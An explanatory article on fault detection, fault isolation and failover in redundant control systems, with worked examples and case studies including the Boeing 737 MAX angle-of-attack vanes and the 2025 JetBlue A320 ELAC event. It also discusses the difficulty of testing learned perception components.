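# Fault isolation and testing before failover in control systems with learned components

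## Redundant control and the steps of a failover

A redundant control system has more than one component that can do the same job, so the job continues when one component stops or gives wrong results. Failover is the transfer of a function from a component to its backup. Aircraft, spacecraft, nuclear power plants and some cars rely on it. A failover helps only if the system switches off the right component and the backup works, so most of the engineering goes into the checks around the transfer.

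Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, trace the idea of redundant computation to an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, in which Dionysius Lardner advised having separate and independent computers make the same computation, preferably by different methods. The electronic machines of the late 1940s had unreliable parts, so their builders duplicated circuits and compared the results, or triplicated them and took a vote. In the 1970s, NASA's F-8 research programme replaced the mechanical links between pilot and control surfaces with computers and electrical signals, as Hitt and Mulcare (2001) recount in *Fault-Tolerant Avionics*. Such an aircraft can be lost if all its computers fail.

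### The control loop and its spare channels

In a control loop, a sensor measures a quantity, a controller compares the measurement with the desired value and computes a command, and an actuator carries it out. The sensor then measures the result, and the cycle repeats.

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann et al., 2021) describes a simple case, a steer-by-wire system, in which electronics alone set the angle of a car's wheels. A control unit receives the desired steering angle, reads the actual angle from two electric motors on the steering rack, and computes the torque needed to correct the difference. It divides that torque τ between motors A and B, so that τ = τ_A + τ_B.

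Every physical part of a control loop eventually wears out, and vibration, humidity, heat and electrical disturbances make it wear out faster. Many machines should stop when a fault occurs, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a driverless car has no driver to take over. Designers therefore give these loops spare channels, each a complete copy of the function from input to output. According to Hitt and Mulcare, automatic landing systems in airliners must usually survive any single component failure, and electronic primary flight controls must usually survive two. The channels need separate power supplies and clocks because one electrical fault could otherwise disable them all.

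A standby is a backup channel that is not in command. In *Fault-Tolerant Computing*, Nelson distinguishes hot standbys from cold ones. A hot standby continuously performs the same operations as the active channel and can take over without preparation. A cold standby is unpowered or doing other work, so the system must start and initialise it first. Cold standbys save energy and wear but delay the takeover. As a compromise, some systems periodically send the standby a saved copy of the working state, so that it can resume from the last copy.

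Some redundant systems can tolerate a fault without switching to a backup. With three channels and a voter that passes on the majority value, one wrong channel has no effect on the output. This is called masking. But masking alone hides the loss of a channel, and the vote can then fail if a second channel is lost. Avižienis and colleagues note that practical designs therefore usually add error detection to the voter, and often disconnect the bad channel as well.

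Two further terms describe how a design behaves after a fault. A fail-silent component stops sending output when an internal check fails. A fail-operational system continues its function at full performance. Stolte and colleagues prefer to call reduced but safe operation "fail-degraded", though they found that some authors also apply "fail-operational" to systems that keep only a core function.

Their steering example shows that the label depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Suppose the car needs up to 10 units of torque, and motor A stops applying torque when it detects a fault. Taken alone, motor A has stopped doing its job, though safely. If motor B can supply all 10 units, the steering as a whole is fail-operational for that fault. If B can supply only 6, the steering is fail-degraded, provided that 6 units are enough to drive the car safely. Each label also holds only for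 a stated combination of faults. Car designers commonly assume one fault at a time, so a label based on that assumption gives no assurance about two faults at once.

### Fault, error and failure

A fault is a defect or wrong condition in a component, an error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is the wrong service that results. For example, a short circuit in a flight control computer is a fault. If it holds a signal line permanently at 1, the computer calculates a wrong command, which is an error. The system fails when that command reaches the actuator and drives a control surface to the end of its travel, which pilots and engineers call a hardover.

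The chain from fault to error to failure can stop at either step. While the correct value on the line is 1, the short circuit has no effect, and the fault is dormant. An error may also disappear when the program overwrites the wrong value before using it. Whether something is called a fault or a failure also depends on the level of description. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, treats the failure of a component as a fault in the larger system that contains it, so the computer's failure is a fault in the aircraft.

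"Isolation" is the most confusing of these terms because control engineers and computer engineers define it differently. In control engineering, *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines fault isolation as determining a fault's kind, location and time of detection. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell give the computer engineering definition, which is the physical or logical exclusion of the faulty component from further service. A log entry that a system "isolated the fault" at a certain second might therefore mean that the faulty component was disconnected by then, or that the system had only identified it and it was still driving the actuator. The terms "locating a fault" and "disconnecting a component" avoid this ambiguity.

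### The sequence

Published lists divide a failover into different steps. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell list four after detection: diagnosis, disconnection, reconfiguration, and a reinitialisation that checks and records the new arrangement. Hitt and Mulcare ask, before disconnection, whether the failure is permanent or transient. If that question and the check of the standby count as separate steps, a failover runs as follows.

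1. Detect the error. Two channels disagree, a message comes late, or a measurement departs from the value that a model or another channel predicts (the difference is a residual). A system that misses the error keeps sending wrong commands, and a second fault may occur while the first is still hidden.

2. Locate the fault. Two disagreeing channels raise an alarm but, as Nelson points out, do not show which of them is wrong. A system that switches on the alarm alone may turn off the healthy one.

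3. Test the suspect. The system checks whether this component caused the error and whether the fault persists. Without the test, a passing disturbance can cost the system a good channel. Hitt and Mulcare cite studies in which permanent faults caused only a small fraction of detected errors. The system may also replace a controller when the real fault lies in a sensor that feeds the backup as well.

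4. Disconnect the component. The system can cut its power, force its output into an inactive state, or instruct all other units to ignore it. If the old component stays connected, two channels command one actuator, and in the steering example one motor may push against the other.

5. Check the standby. A channel that has sat idle for months can have a fault that nothing has yet revealed, and a system that does not look may exchange one faulty channel for another. Preflight tests on aircraft deliberately trigger seldom-used comparison circuits to find such faults.

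6. Connect the standby. The backup takes command from the machine's present state. If this step fails to happen, nobody and nothing controls the loop; if the backup starts from old values, the actuator may jump.

7. Decide whether the old component may return. With no rule for this, a component with an intermittent fault can go in and out of command, disturbing the machine at each change. Some textbook definitions that Stolte and colleagues review require a system that has entered a safe state to stay there until a further measure, such as an external reset, releases it.

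Detection, location and recovery can each fail. A system's coverage is the probability that all three succeed, given that a fault has occurred.

### When there is no time to test first

The sequence has to finish before the fault does harm. The international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, ISO 26262, calls the limit the fault-tolerant time interval. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, give its definition: the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. Everything from the first wrong value to the backup's first effective command must fit inside it:

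t_detect + t_locate + t_test + t_disconnect + t_check + t_connect < T

where T is the interval and each t is the time that one step takes.

Setting T is less exact than the formula suggests. Engineers can record when they inject a fault into a test vehicle, but Jones and colleagues report that current practice relies on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins. They instead compute a score from 0 to 100, based on distance, relative speed, acceleration and conditions such as traffic and visibility, and treat the hazard as beginning when the score reaches a threshold. They measure the time to that threshold across many driving situations and take the shortest for each hazard. Because the limit comes from the worst situation measured, it will be tighter than most real faults require. It still depends on who sets the threshold and which situations are included.

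Suppose a steering fault can carry a car into the next lane within 200 milliseconds. A diagnostic routine that takes one second is too slow to run before the failover, and a cold standby that takes two seconds to start is too slow to take over. The system has to disconnect the suspect component before confirming the fault, connect a hot standby, and test the disconnected component afterwards, when it can no longer affect the steering. It also has to check the standby repeatedly during normal operation, before any fault occurs. Fault location has to be fast or built into the design, for instance by giving each channel its own self-check.

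Disconnecting a component first can do harm if the fault is not real. Hitt and Mulcare warn that these nuisance trips use up spare channels and erode users' confidence, but also that a late reaction may permit a catastrophe. A false trip reduces the machine's margin but does little other harm if the standby is as good as the original. If the backup is slower or cruder, the machine also performs worse until the original returns.

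### What changes with a learned component

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. A typical example is a neural network that marks pedestrians in camera images. Engineers supply many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its outputs agree well with the labels. Nobody writes down the rule the network uses to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. Such a network can miss a person carrying a large sheet of cardboard even when its code and hardware work as built. A wrong output under these conditions is called a functional insufficiency.

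Whether this counts as a fault depends on the definition. ISO 26262 describes a fault as an "abnormal condition", which does not fit a network that is computing exactly what its parameters determine. Avižienis and his co-authors define a fault as the adjudged or hypothesised cause of an error, which is broad enough to include a gap in the training data. The narrower definition limits what a safety claim covers. Stolte and colleagues state that their categories presume a sufficient specification and a complete consideration of technological limitations, and they address ISO 26262 rather than ISO 21448, the companion standard on the safety of the intended functionality. A car that is fail-operational in their sense can keep driving after losing a computer, but the term does not cover cases where every computer in the car fails to detect a pedestrian.

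Detection is the first step that a learned component makes harder. Hitt and Mulcare hold that system-level error detection should rest on a specification of the system's behaviour, with checks that the outputs conform. Engineers can write much of that specification for a braking command, including a maximum value, a maximum rate of change and a deadline. No complete specification exists for recognising pedestrians, because nobody can list the correct answer for every possible image. A check can reject an impossible output, such as a pedestrian moving at 300 kilometres an hour. But if the component dangerously reports an empty road when someone is on it, the check can miss the error because an empty road is a possible output.

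The test of the suspect component is also much less informative. In the later taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues, a dormant fault becomes active when a particular input, its activation pattern, reaches the component. For the network, this pattern may be one rare arrangement of shape, light and background. A second later the image has changed and the output is right again, so a retest on live input suggests a passing disturbance, and a self-test of the processor finds no fault. If the system has stored the original image, and the network always computes the same output from the same input, the test can reproduce the error every time. This shows that the network is wrong about that image, but not how many other images would have the same effect.

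The usual hot standby does not help here. Identical channels protect against hardware faults because hardware components tend to fail independently, but according to the same taxonomy they do not protect against reproducible design faults, which require separately designed channels. Two copies of one trained network, fed by one camera, miss the same pedestrian at the same time. This is a common-cause failure, in which several channels fail from one shared cause. Designers therefore often look for a different kind of backup, usually a simpler controller whose behaviour they can verify. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor hands control to such a backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could no longer save it.

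The decision about when to return a component to control also changes. A broken circuit board can return once it is repaired. A learned component that misread one scene has no broken part to repair, and after the scene passes it works as well as it did before, with the same weakness. Keeping it out of control may mean driving for hours on a cruder backup. Before restoring it, the system needs some evidence that the component will handle the upcoming inputs well, which a hardware test cannot provide.

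## Detecting a fault and finding the faulty component

A control system rarely has the correct value to compare a measurement with, so it uses substitutes: the same quantity from another channel, a prediction from a model, or a rule about which values are possible. Hitt and Mulcare list seven kinds of check for aircraft systems:

- replication checks compare the results of two or more channels;
- timing checks test whether a result arrives by its deadline;
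- reversal checks work backwards from an output to the input that should have produced it;
- coding checks use extra bits stored with the data;
- reasonableness checks compare a value with physical limits;
- structural checks look for damage to the organisation of stored data;
- diagnostic checks run a component on inputs with known answers.

### Comparing two or three channels

A system with two channels can subtract one output from the other and raise an alarm if the difference is too large. Some designs require healthy channels to agree in every bit, and others accept any difference within a threshold. Requiring exact agreement reveals even tiny errors, but it works only if both channels do the same computation on the same inputs at the same moment.

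Detecting faults by comparing redundant computers takes preparation, as in the Airborne Advanced Reconfigurable Computer System (ARCS), a 1970s design for commercial aircraft. *Critical Fault Patterns Determination in Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems* (McCluskey and Losq, 1978) describes its three channels, each with its own sensors, computer and servos, and each able to fly the aircraft alone. The channels exchange their sensor readings, correct them for known errors and combine them, so that all three computers start from identical data. Any later difference between the computers indicates a fault. The computers also signal to one another at the start of each time frame and wait until all are ready. A watchdog, a timer on separate hardware, disengages a channel's servos if the signal from that channel's computer comes too early or too late. It clears the fault indication if the signal is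 on time in a following frame.

With three channels, the system can take a vote. For a single bit, the majority of channels a, b and c is

(a AND b) OR (b AND c) OR (a AND c).

For continuous measurements, a voter can output the middle value. If three sensors read 4.9, 5.1 and 27, the middle value is 5.1, while the average would be 12.3.

McCluskey and Losq show that the rule that a three-channel vote survives one fault and fails at the second is only approximate. A single fault in the voter can defeat the vote. If the voter's final OR gate sticks at 1, the output is 1 whatever the channels compute. Some double faults, however, do no harm. If one channel's output sticks at 0 and another's at 1, they cancel out and the healthy channel decides every vote. McCluskey and Losq cite earlier work that found many such compensating pairs, which make three-channel systems more reliable than the rule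 would predict.

### Residuals against a model

A model can provide a comparison when there is no second sensor, or when two sensors disagree. If y(k) is the measurement at sample k and ŷ(k) is the model's prediction, the residual is

r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k).

Suppose an aircraft at 3,000 metres is climbing at 10 metres per second. The model predicts that it will be at 3,010 metres one second later. If the altimeter then reads 3,050 metres, the residual is 40 metres, which is hard to explain unless the altimeter or the climb rate measurement is faulty.

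Engineers call this analytical or virtual redundancy. Military Aerospace's *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* gives airspeed, attitude and acceleration as examples of measurements that depend on one another, so a computer can detect when one no longer fits the rest. The method saves the weight of another sensor, but the residual also includes the model's errors, so a gust or ice can produce a large residual even when every sensor works.

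The choice of prediction affects which faults the system can detect. ARCS compares each sensor reading with the average from the previous cycle, which reveals sudden jumps. A sensor that drifts slowly would pass this test, since each reading is close to the last. ARCS therefore also keeps a running estimate of each sensor's bias and declares a fault when the bias reaches a set level.

### Setting the threshold

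Healthy residuals are never exactly zero, so the system needs a threshold. A low one causes false alarms, and a high one misses faults.

Suppose a system takes 50 samples a second. Healthy residuals follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each sample is independent of the last, and a fault raises the mean to 4. The system sounds an alarm whenever a residual exceeds the threshold.

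| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Chance of missing the fault in one sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 seconds | 2% |
| 3 | 15 seconds | 16% |
| 4 | 11 minutes | 50% |
| 5 | 19 hours | 84% |

None of these thresholds is good enough for an aircraft. Even the highest would give a false alarm about once a day, and it would miss the fault in most samples.

A persistence counter raises an alarm only after several exceedances in a row. With a threshold of 3 and a count of three, the average time between false alarms rises from 15 seconds to about 94 days, because three independent noise peaks must occur in a row. The average detection delay also rises, from about 24 milliseconds to 86. Detection alone would therefore use over 40 per cent of the 200 milliseconds allowed for the whole failover in the earlier steering example.

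The 94-day figure holds only if samples are independent. A half-second gust affects 25 samples in a row, so a counter of three would treat it as a fault. The count has to outlast ordinary disturbances, which may take longer than the fault-tolerant time interval permits. Hitt and Mulcare warn that a transient fault can last long enough to look permanent.

ARCS responds to a suspected fault immediately but decides later whether the fault is permanent. When a sensor reading looks wrong, the software sets a "do-not-use" flag and ignores that sensor. If the reading becomes acceptable after a delay, the software removes the flag; if not, it permanently disconnects the sensor from the computations. The system treats computers similarly. After a disagreement, it disengages the affected servo and tries to restore the computer with data from a healthy channel. It declares the fault permanent only when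 the number of disagreements exceeds a limit. A false alarm therefore removes a channel for a short time instead of the rest of the flight.

### The cumulative-sum test

Persistence counters perform badly on small faults. If a fault raises the mean residual to 1.5 instead of 4, most samples stay below the threshold of 3, and three exceedances in a row take over a minute on average. Yet the fault leaves clear evidence, since the residuals are too high on average. The cumulative-sum test adds up that evidence:

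S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + r(k) − v), with an alarm when S(k) > h.

The sum starts at zero. Each sample adds the residual minus an allowance v, and taking the maximum with zero keeps the sum from becoming negative. While the system is healthy, the residuals average zero, so subtracting the allowance brings the sum back toward zero. After a fault, the residuals exceed the allowance and the sum grows until it passes the limit h.

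With v = 0.5, h = 5 and a steady faulty residual of 1.5, each sample adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 to S. On the fifth sample S equals the limit but doesn't exceed it, so the alarm comes on the sixth, after 120 milliseconds at 50 samples a second. A steady residual of 4 would add 3.5 each time and cause an alarm on the second sample. To detect negative residuals as well, the system runs a second sum with the residual's sign reversed.

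The limit h sets the trade between false alarms and delay. For the noise in this example and v = 0.5, a standard approximation for the average number of samples between false alarms is

N ≈ 2(e^b − b − 1), where b = h + 1.17.

With h = 5, false alarms are about 940 samples apart, or one every 19 seconds, which is far too many. With h = 10, they are about 140,000 samples apart, or one every 47 minutes. Doubling h makes false alarms about 150 times rarer, but it delays the alarm for a steady residual of 1.5 from the sixth sample to the eleventh. Eleven samples take 220 milliseconds, which is too long for the steering example.

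The allowance v also limits how small a fault the test can find. A steady residual of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum. Engineers can lower v to catch smaller faults, but noise then accumulates more easily and they have to raise h again. They therefore need to determine the smallest fault that can do harm and tune the test for that size.

### Finding the faulty sensor with a signature table

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives several reasons for locating a fault as well as detecting it. Some faults are more serious than others and need a different response. Designers can also use fault statistics to see which components to improve, and regulators can use them to help trace responsibility after an accident.

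One way to locate a fault is to compute several residuals, each sensitive to different components, and check which exceed their thresholds. Suppose sensors A, B and C measure the same quantity. The system compares each pair and records 1 if the difference is too large and 0 otherwise.

| Faulty sensors | AB | BC | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
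| Any two, with different errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A fault in sensor A trips both residuals that include A, but not BC. Each single-sensor fault has its own pattern, or signature, so the system can look up the faulty sensor. Faults in any two sensors trip all three residuals, so the system can detect a serious problem but cannot identify the sensor that still works.

If two sensors have the same error, the table identifies the wrong sensor as faulty. Suppose A and B both read 10 units too high. Their readings match each other but not C's, which is the signature of a fault in C. The system then disconnects the only healthy sensor. Separate hardware faults rarely produce equal errors, but a shared cause, such as ice on two probes, can.

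Noise can also distort a signature. Suppose the true value is 100 and the threshold is 3. Sensor A has a fault and reads 104, while normal noise makes B read 101.5 and C read 99.5. The differences are 2.5 for AB, 2 for BC and 4.5 for AC, so only AC trips. No row in the table has that pattern, which could mean a fault in A with AB missed or a fault in C with BC missed. The system has to wait for another residual to trip before it can locate the fault, so location can take longer than detection.

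ARCS uses the same idea along the path from sensor to actuator. It compares the sensors first, then the computed outputs, then the servo currents. If the servo currents disagree while the computed outputs agree, the software attributes the fault to the servo and disengages it. If the computed outputs disagree, the fault is in a computer, since all computers received the same inputs.

### How many units it takes to locate k faults

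The computers in a redundant system can also test one another. In 1967 Franco Preparata, Gernot Metze and Robert Chien asked how many faulty units such a system can locate. In their model, a healthy unit always reports the true condition of the unit it tests, while a faulty one may report anything. A system is k-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty unit when at most k are faulty. Antonante and colleagues credit the three researchers with the concept of diagnosability.

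They proved that this requires at least 2k + 1 units. To see why, suppose there are only 2k units, in two groups of k, and every unit passes the members of its own group and fails the members of the other. The first group could be healthy and the second faulty, if the faulty units happen to pass one another and fail the healthy ones. But the results would be the same if the second group were healthy and the first faulty, so no analysis of the results can determine which group is faulty.

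With k = 1, at most one unit is faulty. If two channels, A and B, disagree, a third unit, C, is needed to tell which one is at fault. When all three test each other, and A and B pass each other but both fail C, then C is faulty. If A were faulty, B would be healthy and would have failed A. A must therefore be healthy, so its test of C is correct, whatever C reports.

The system must have enough units, and at least k others must test each one. With fewer testers, all of them could be faulty, and there would be no way to determine the unit's condition.

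The 2k + 1 limit covers the worst case, and a system sometimes needs fewer sensors. If the earlier table had a fourth sensor, D, and A and B failed with different errors, C and D would be the only pair that agreed, so the system could locate both faults with four sensors instead of five. But if A and B had the same error, they would also agree with each other, and the system couldn't tell which pair was correct.

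When two channels disagree, evidence other than the comparison can also identify the faulty one. ARCS continues with two channels after losing one, and then with a single channel. When the last two disagree, each searches a shared record of internal checks for related faults, such as memory errors and failed self-tests. Because this evidence is weaker, the design goals were lower for later faults. ARCS was to survive every first fault with three channels, have coverage of at least 0.95 for a second fault in the computer and interface modules, and detect a fault in the last channel with probability 0.90. Another solution, used in NASA's Orion spacecraft, is to build each channel from two processors that check each other, so that a disagreement within a pair identifies the faulty channel.

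### When a faulty unit sends different values to different units

Voting relies on every unit receiving the same values. A faulty transmitter can prevent this by sending a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, which one receiver reads as 1 and another as 0. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named such behaviour a Byzantine fault in 1982, after imaginary Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

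Three units cannot handle even one such fault. Suppose A sends 1 to B and 0 to C, and B and C then compare what they received. B has a 1 from A and a message from C that A sent 0. B would have the same two messages if A were healthy and had sent 1 to both, and a faulty C had reported the 1 as a 0. B therefore cannot determine whether A or C is faulty.

A fourth unit, D, resolves this. If A is faulty, B, C and D exchange what they received, end up with the same three values, and choose the same majority. If C is faulty, B and D each have two correct copies and one wrong one. In general, agreement despite f Byzantine faults requires at least 3f + 1 units, compared with the 2k + 1 needed to locate k faults when units test one another. For two faults, that is seven units instead of five. The units also need f + 1 rounds of messages, which use up part of the fault-tolerant time interval. Fewer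 units are enough if every message carries a digital signature that a faulty unit cannot forge.

A three-channel system such as ARCS is vulnerable to this problem when its channels exchange sensor data. If one channel sends different readings to the other two, the healthy computers start from different inputs and can produce different outputs. Comparing the outputs would then indicate a computer fault where none exists.

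### Plausibility checks on the Boeing 737 MAX

Adding units is expensive, and existing aircraft may have no room for them. The Boeing 737 MAX has two vanes that measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In the crashes of 2018 and 2019, a false reading from one vane activated flight control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software used only one vane at a time, so it did not check the reading against the other vane's.

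Comparing the vanes reveals a disagreement but cannot show which vane is wrong. The threshold for disagreement is also hard to set, because two working vanes can give different readings. Satcom Guru's *Mid-Value Select (MVS)* (2021), a commentator's analysis, explains that air flows differently past the left and right sides of the fuselage when the aircraft flies slightly sideways. The aircraft's "AOA disagree" alert relies on this kind of comparison. According to Boeing's *737 MAX software updates*, the alert helps pilots understand why the captain's and first officer's displays show different speeds and altitudes.

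Boeing has since developed software that checks whether each vane responds as expected from the physics of flight. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five monitors that do this in particular phases of flight. As the aircraft pitches up to take off, each vane should rotate briefly to a high value. Once the aircraft has gained enough speed, the readings should fall to near zero. If the left vane responds at takeoff and the right one does not move, the software can identify the right one as faulty without a third sensor for comparison.

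Military Aerospace explains that once a monitor has found a faulty vane, the system can block its readings or replace them with a default value. Other computers use the vane's angle-of-attack reading to correct airspeed and altitude, so one bad vane could otherwise corrupt all three.

Such checks can locate a fault that affects both vanes equally, which comparing the vanes cannot do. But each check applies only when engineers know what the reading should be. A vane that sticks at a normal value during cruise will have passed the takeoff check, and it may show no error until the aircraft next changes its attitude. Monitors for neural networks that interpret images have to use other kinds of evidence.

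### The Airbus A320 event of 30 October 2025

On that day a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation summary reproduced on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). The crew diverted to Tampa.

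Attention soon turned to the two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs. ELAC 2 normally controls the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up and down, and ELAC 1 is the standby. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025) quotes the airline's fault report, which records a pitch fault message for ELAC 2. Technicians concluded from the flight data recorder that this computer was the cause and replaced it. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), adds that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover."

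A month later, Airbus told airlines in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that one combination of ELAC hardware and software, version L104, was vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software versions did not have the problem, and airlines had to return both computers on each affected aircraft to version L103+ before the next flight. The FAA estimates in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that about 550 US aircraft might need the change.

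A particle of radiation can flip a bit in a chip's memory. Software cannot prevent this, but it can detect and repair the damage, so a software update could make a computer more sensitive to radiation. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, part of an exchange between safety engineers, Daniels (2025) recalls that the landing gear software of the larger Airbus A380 kept three copies of critical data, one with every bit inverted. If the value is 0101, memory holds 0101, 0101 and 1010. When a particle changes the first copy to 0111, the software inverts the third, finds that it matches the second, and restores the first. The inverted copy also exposes a fault that sets all the memory to zero, which three identical copies would not do because they would still match.

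Other protections work on single bits. The Safety-Critical Systems Club newsletter (SCSC, 2026) lists several, including parity bits and Hamming codes. A parity bit reveals that one bit has flipped but not which one. A Hamming code uses several overlapping parity checks, and the pattern of failed checks identifies the flipped bit, just as the pattern of residuals identifies a faulty sensor. A software version that left some data without such protection would be more vulnerable to bit flips, even on unchanged hardware. Airbus did not say in its alert whether L104 left data unprotected in this way.

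In the same exchange, Jepson (2025, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*) asks the more basic question of why a single event could affect the aircraft at all, when redundant hardware normally protects against it. Both computers ran the same software and so had the same weakness, but a particle would normally disturb only one of them at a time, and the other should have been able to take over.

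The official documents do not explain which faults the redundancy caught and which it missed. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, issued by the European regulator EASA in July 2026, still calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", and the NTSB's summary describes the investigation as ongoing. The fault message shows that the system detected a problem in ELAC 2. The autopilot stayed engaged and limited the loss of height. If an ELAC command caused the pitch-down, no check stopped that command before it moved the aircraft.

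The published record does not give the order of the wrong command, the fault message and the switchover. ELAC 2 may have sent a wrong command for several seconds before the system detected it and switched to ELAC 1. If so, the remedy is faster detection. If the switchover itself caused the pitch-down, the transfer between the computers needs correction. Passengers who have sued JetBlue and Airbus favour the second explanation. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their complaint alleges that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during ELAC switchovers across its fleet. The investigators have not confirmed this.

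## Testing whether the suspect component caused the fault

The fault message on the JetBlue A320 made ELAC 2 a suspect. A suspect component may be healthy. It may be passing on another component's error, or the disturbance that disrupted it may have already ended.

Suppose the steering angle sensor in the steer-by-wire car reads five degrees too high. The control unit then computes the wrong torque, and a check on the torque flags the control unit as faulty, although it is healthy. Errors can also travel backwards along the chain. For example, a short circuit in a motor can pull down the supply voltage and make a healthy control unit restart.

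The order of the alarms does not reliably show where a fault began. In the earlier threshold example, an alarm on a single sample took 24 milliseconds on average, and one that required three exceedances in a row took 86. If the sensor has the slower check and the control unit the faster one, the control unit's alarm may come first even though the fault is in the sensor.

The duration of the fault also matters. A transient fault, such as a burst of electrical interference, disappears by itself. A permanent fault stays until someone repairs it. An intermittent fault comes and goes. For example, a cracked solder joint may open only when the circuit board is warm. All three can produce the same error in a single control cycle, but they call for different responses. A component that has had one transient fault should stay in service, but one with an intermittent fault should be taken out of service,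 even though it will pass most tests.

### Built-in self-tests

A built-in self-test is a check that a component runs on itself. To test memory, a program writes a pattern such as 0101 to each location, reads it back, and repeats the check with 1010, so that every bit has to hold both values. To test a processor, a program runs a fixed sequence of instructions, compresses the results into one number, and compares it with the number that a healthy processor produces. To test an output circuit, engineers can connect the output to a spare input, where the computer checks for the voltage it set.

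Some of these tests disturb the component. A memory test overwrites the data in each block, so a channel in command has to save the block first and restore it afterwards. Designers therefore run the long tests at power-up and the short ones between control cycles.

Engineers rate a self-test by the share of a list of assumed faults that it detects, typically signal lines stuck at 0 or 1. A 90 per cent rating therefore does not cover a signal that arrives slightly late under full load, or a program that correctly carries out a wrong requirement. A computer that passes may still have a broken cable to its sensor if the test does not include the cable. A processor that can no longer compare two numbers correctly may also report that it has passed, which is one reason to put a watchdog on separate hardware.

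### Swapping one unit at a time

Suppose a machine has two identical channels and only channel 1 gives wrong outputs. A technician swaps the two control units. If the error moves to channel 2, the fault is in the control unit. If it stays in channel 1, the fault is in something that did not move, such as the sensor, the wiring or the power supply. A faulty supply can damage the healthy unit too, so it helps to measure the supply voltage before the swap.

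The method depends on changing one thing at a time. A technician who replaces the control unit and the sensor together may fix the channel without learning which was faulty. Even swapping one unit can make the error disappear when that unit was healthy, because unplugging and plugging in units can scrape corrosion off a connector, and switching the power off and on can clear corrupted data. The technician can check for this by refitting the original unit. If the error returns, there is much stronger evidence that the unit is faulty.

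If a fault is intermittent, engineers must decide how long to run the system after the swap before concluding that the fault is gone. Suppose the fault causes an error at random, once in 10 hours on average. If the swap didn't remove it, the chance of seeing no errors in t hours is e^(−t/10). That chance is 37 per cent after 10 hours and takes 30 hours to fall to 5 per cent. For rare events the wait is impractically long. Technicians replaced ELAC 2 after the A320's descent, but if radiation caused the event, the aircraft would very probably have flown without a repeat even with the old computer, so later trouble-free flights are poor evidence that the old computer was defective.

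Swapping components one by one is slow when a chain has many suspects. If engineers know what the signal should be at each point, they can measure it halfway along the chain instead. Provided that only one component is faulty and errors travel only forwards, a correct signal there rules out the first half, and a wrong one rules out the second. They can then repeat the test on the remaining half, finding the faulty component among eight in three measurements.

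### Reproducing the fault offline

In a reproduction test, engineers feed the recorded inputs to the same hardware and software in a laboratory, where a wrong output cannot cause harm. The recording has to include the component's internal state and the timing of messages, because many software faults appear only when two events happen in a particular order. If the error recurs, engineers can remove one condition at a time to see which ones are necessary to produce it.

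Reproducing a failure in the laboratory works well for design faults, because the same program in the same state, with the same inputs and timing, gives the same result. Replay is useful for learned components for the same reason. It works less well for faults such as a worn connector or a radiation strike, so a failed attempt is only weak evidence that a component is sound. A successful attempt shows that certain conditions are enough to cause the failure, but other conditions might produce the same symptoms. The result is more convincing if the laboratory system also reproduces details such as the order of the alarms and the rate of the wrong messages.

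### Injecting an input that separates the hypotheses

A faulty component may behave just like a healthy one for as long as the machine receives only its normal inputs. In active fault diagnosis, the system adds an input chosen to make the two behave differently.

Suppose a healthy actuator that receives the command u produces the output

y = u + w,

where w is noise that always lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A faulty actuator has lost 30 per cent of its effect, so it produces

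y = 0.7u + w.

| Command u | Healthy output | Faulty output | Readings that fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.04 to 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.40 to 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.60 to 0.80 | None |

The ranges stop overlapping when the lowest healthy output exceeds the highest faulty one:

u − 0.1 > 0.7u + 0.1, so 0.3u > 0.2 and u > 0.67.

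One reading is enough to decide between the two hypotheses if the command is above 0.67. A steering actuator receives commands near zero on a straight road, so a weakness may stay hidden until the first sharp bend.

Feedback can hide the fault as well. If the car needs an output of 0.5, the controller raises its command to the weakened actuator until the output reaches 0.5, at a command of about 0.71. A check on the steering angle alone then finds no error, so the test has to compare the output with the command.

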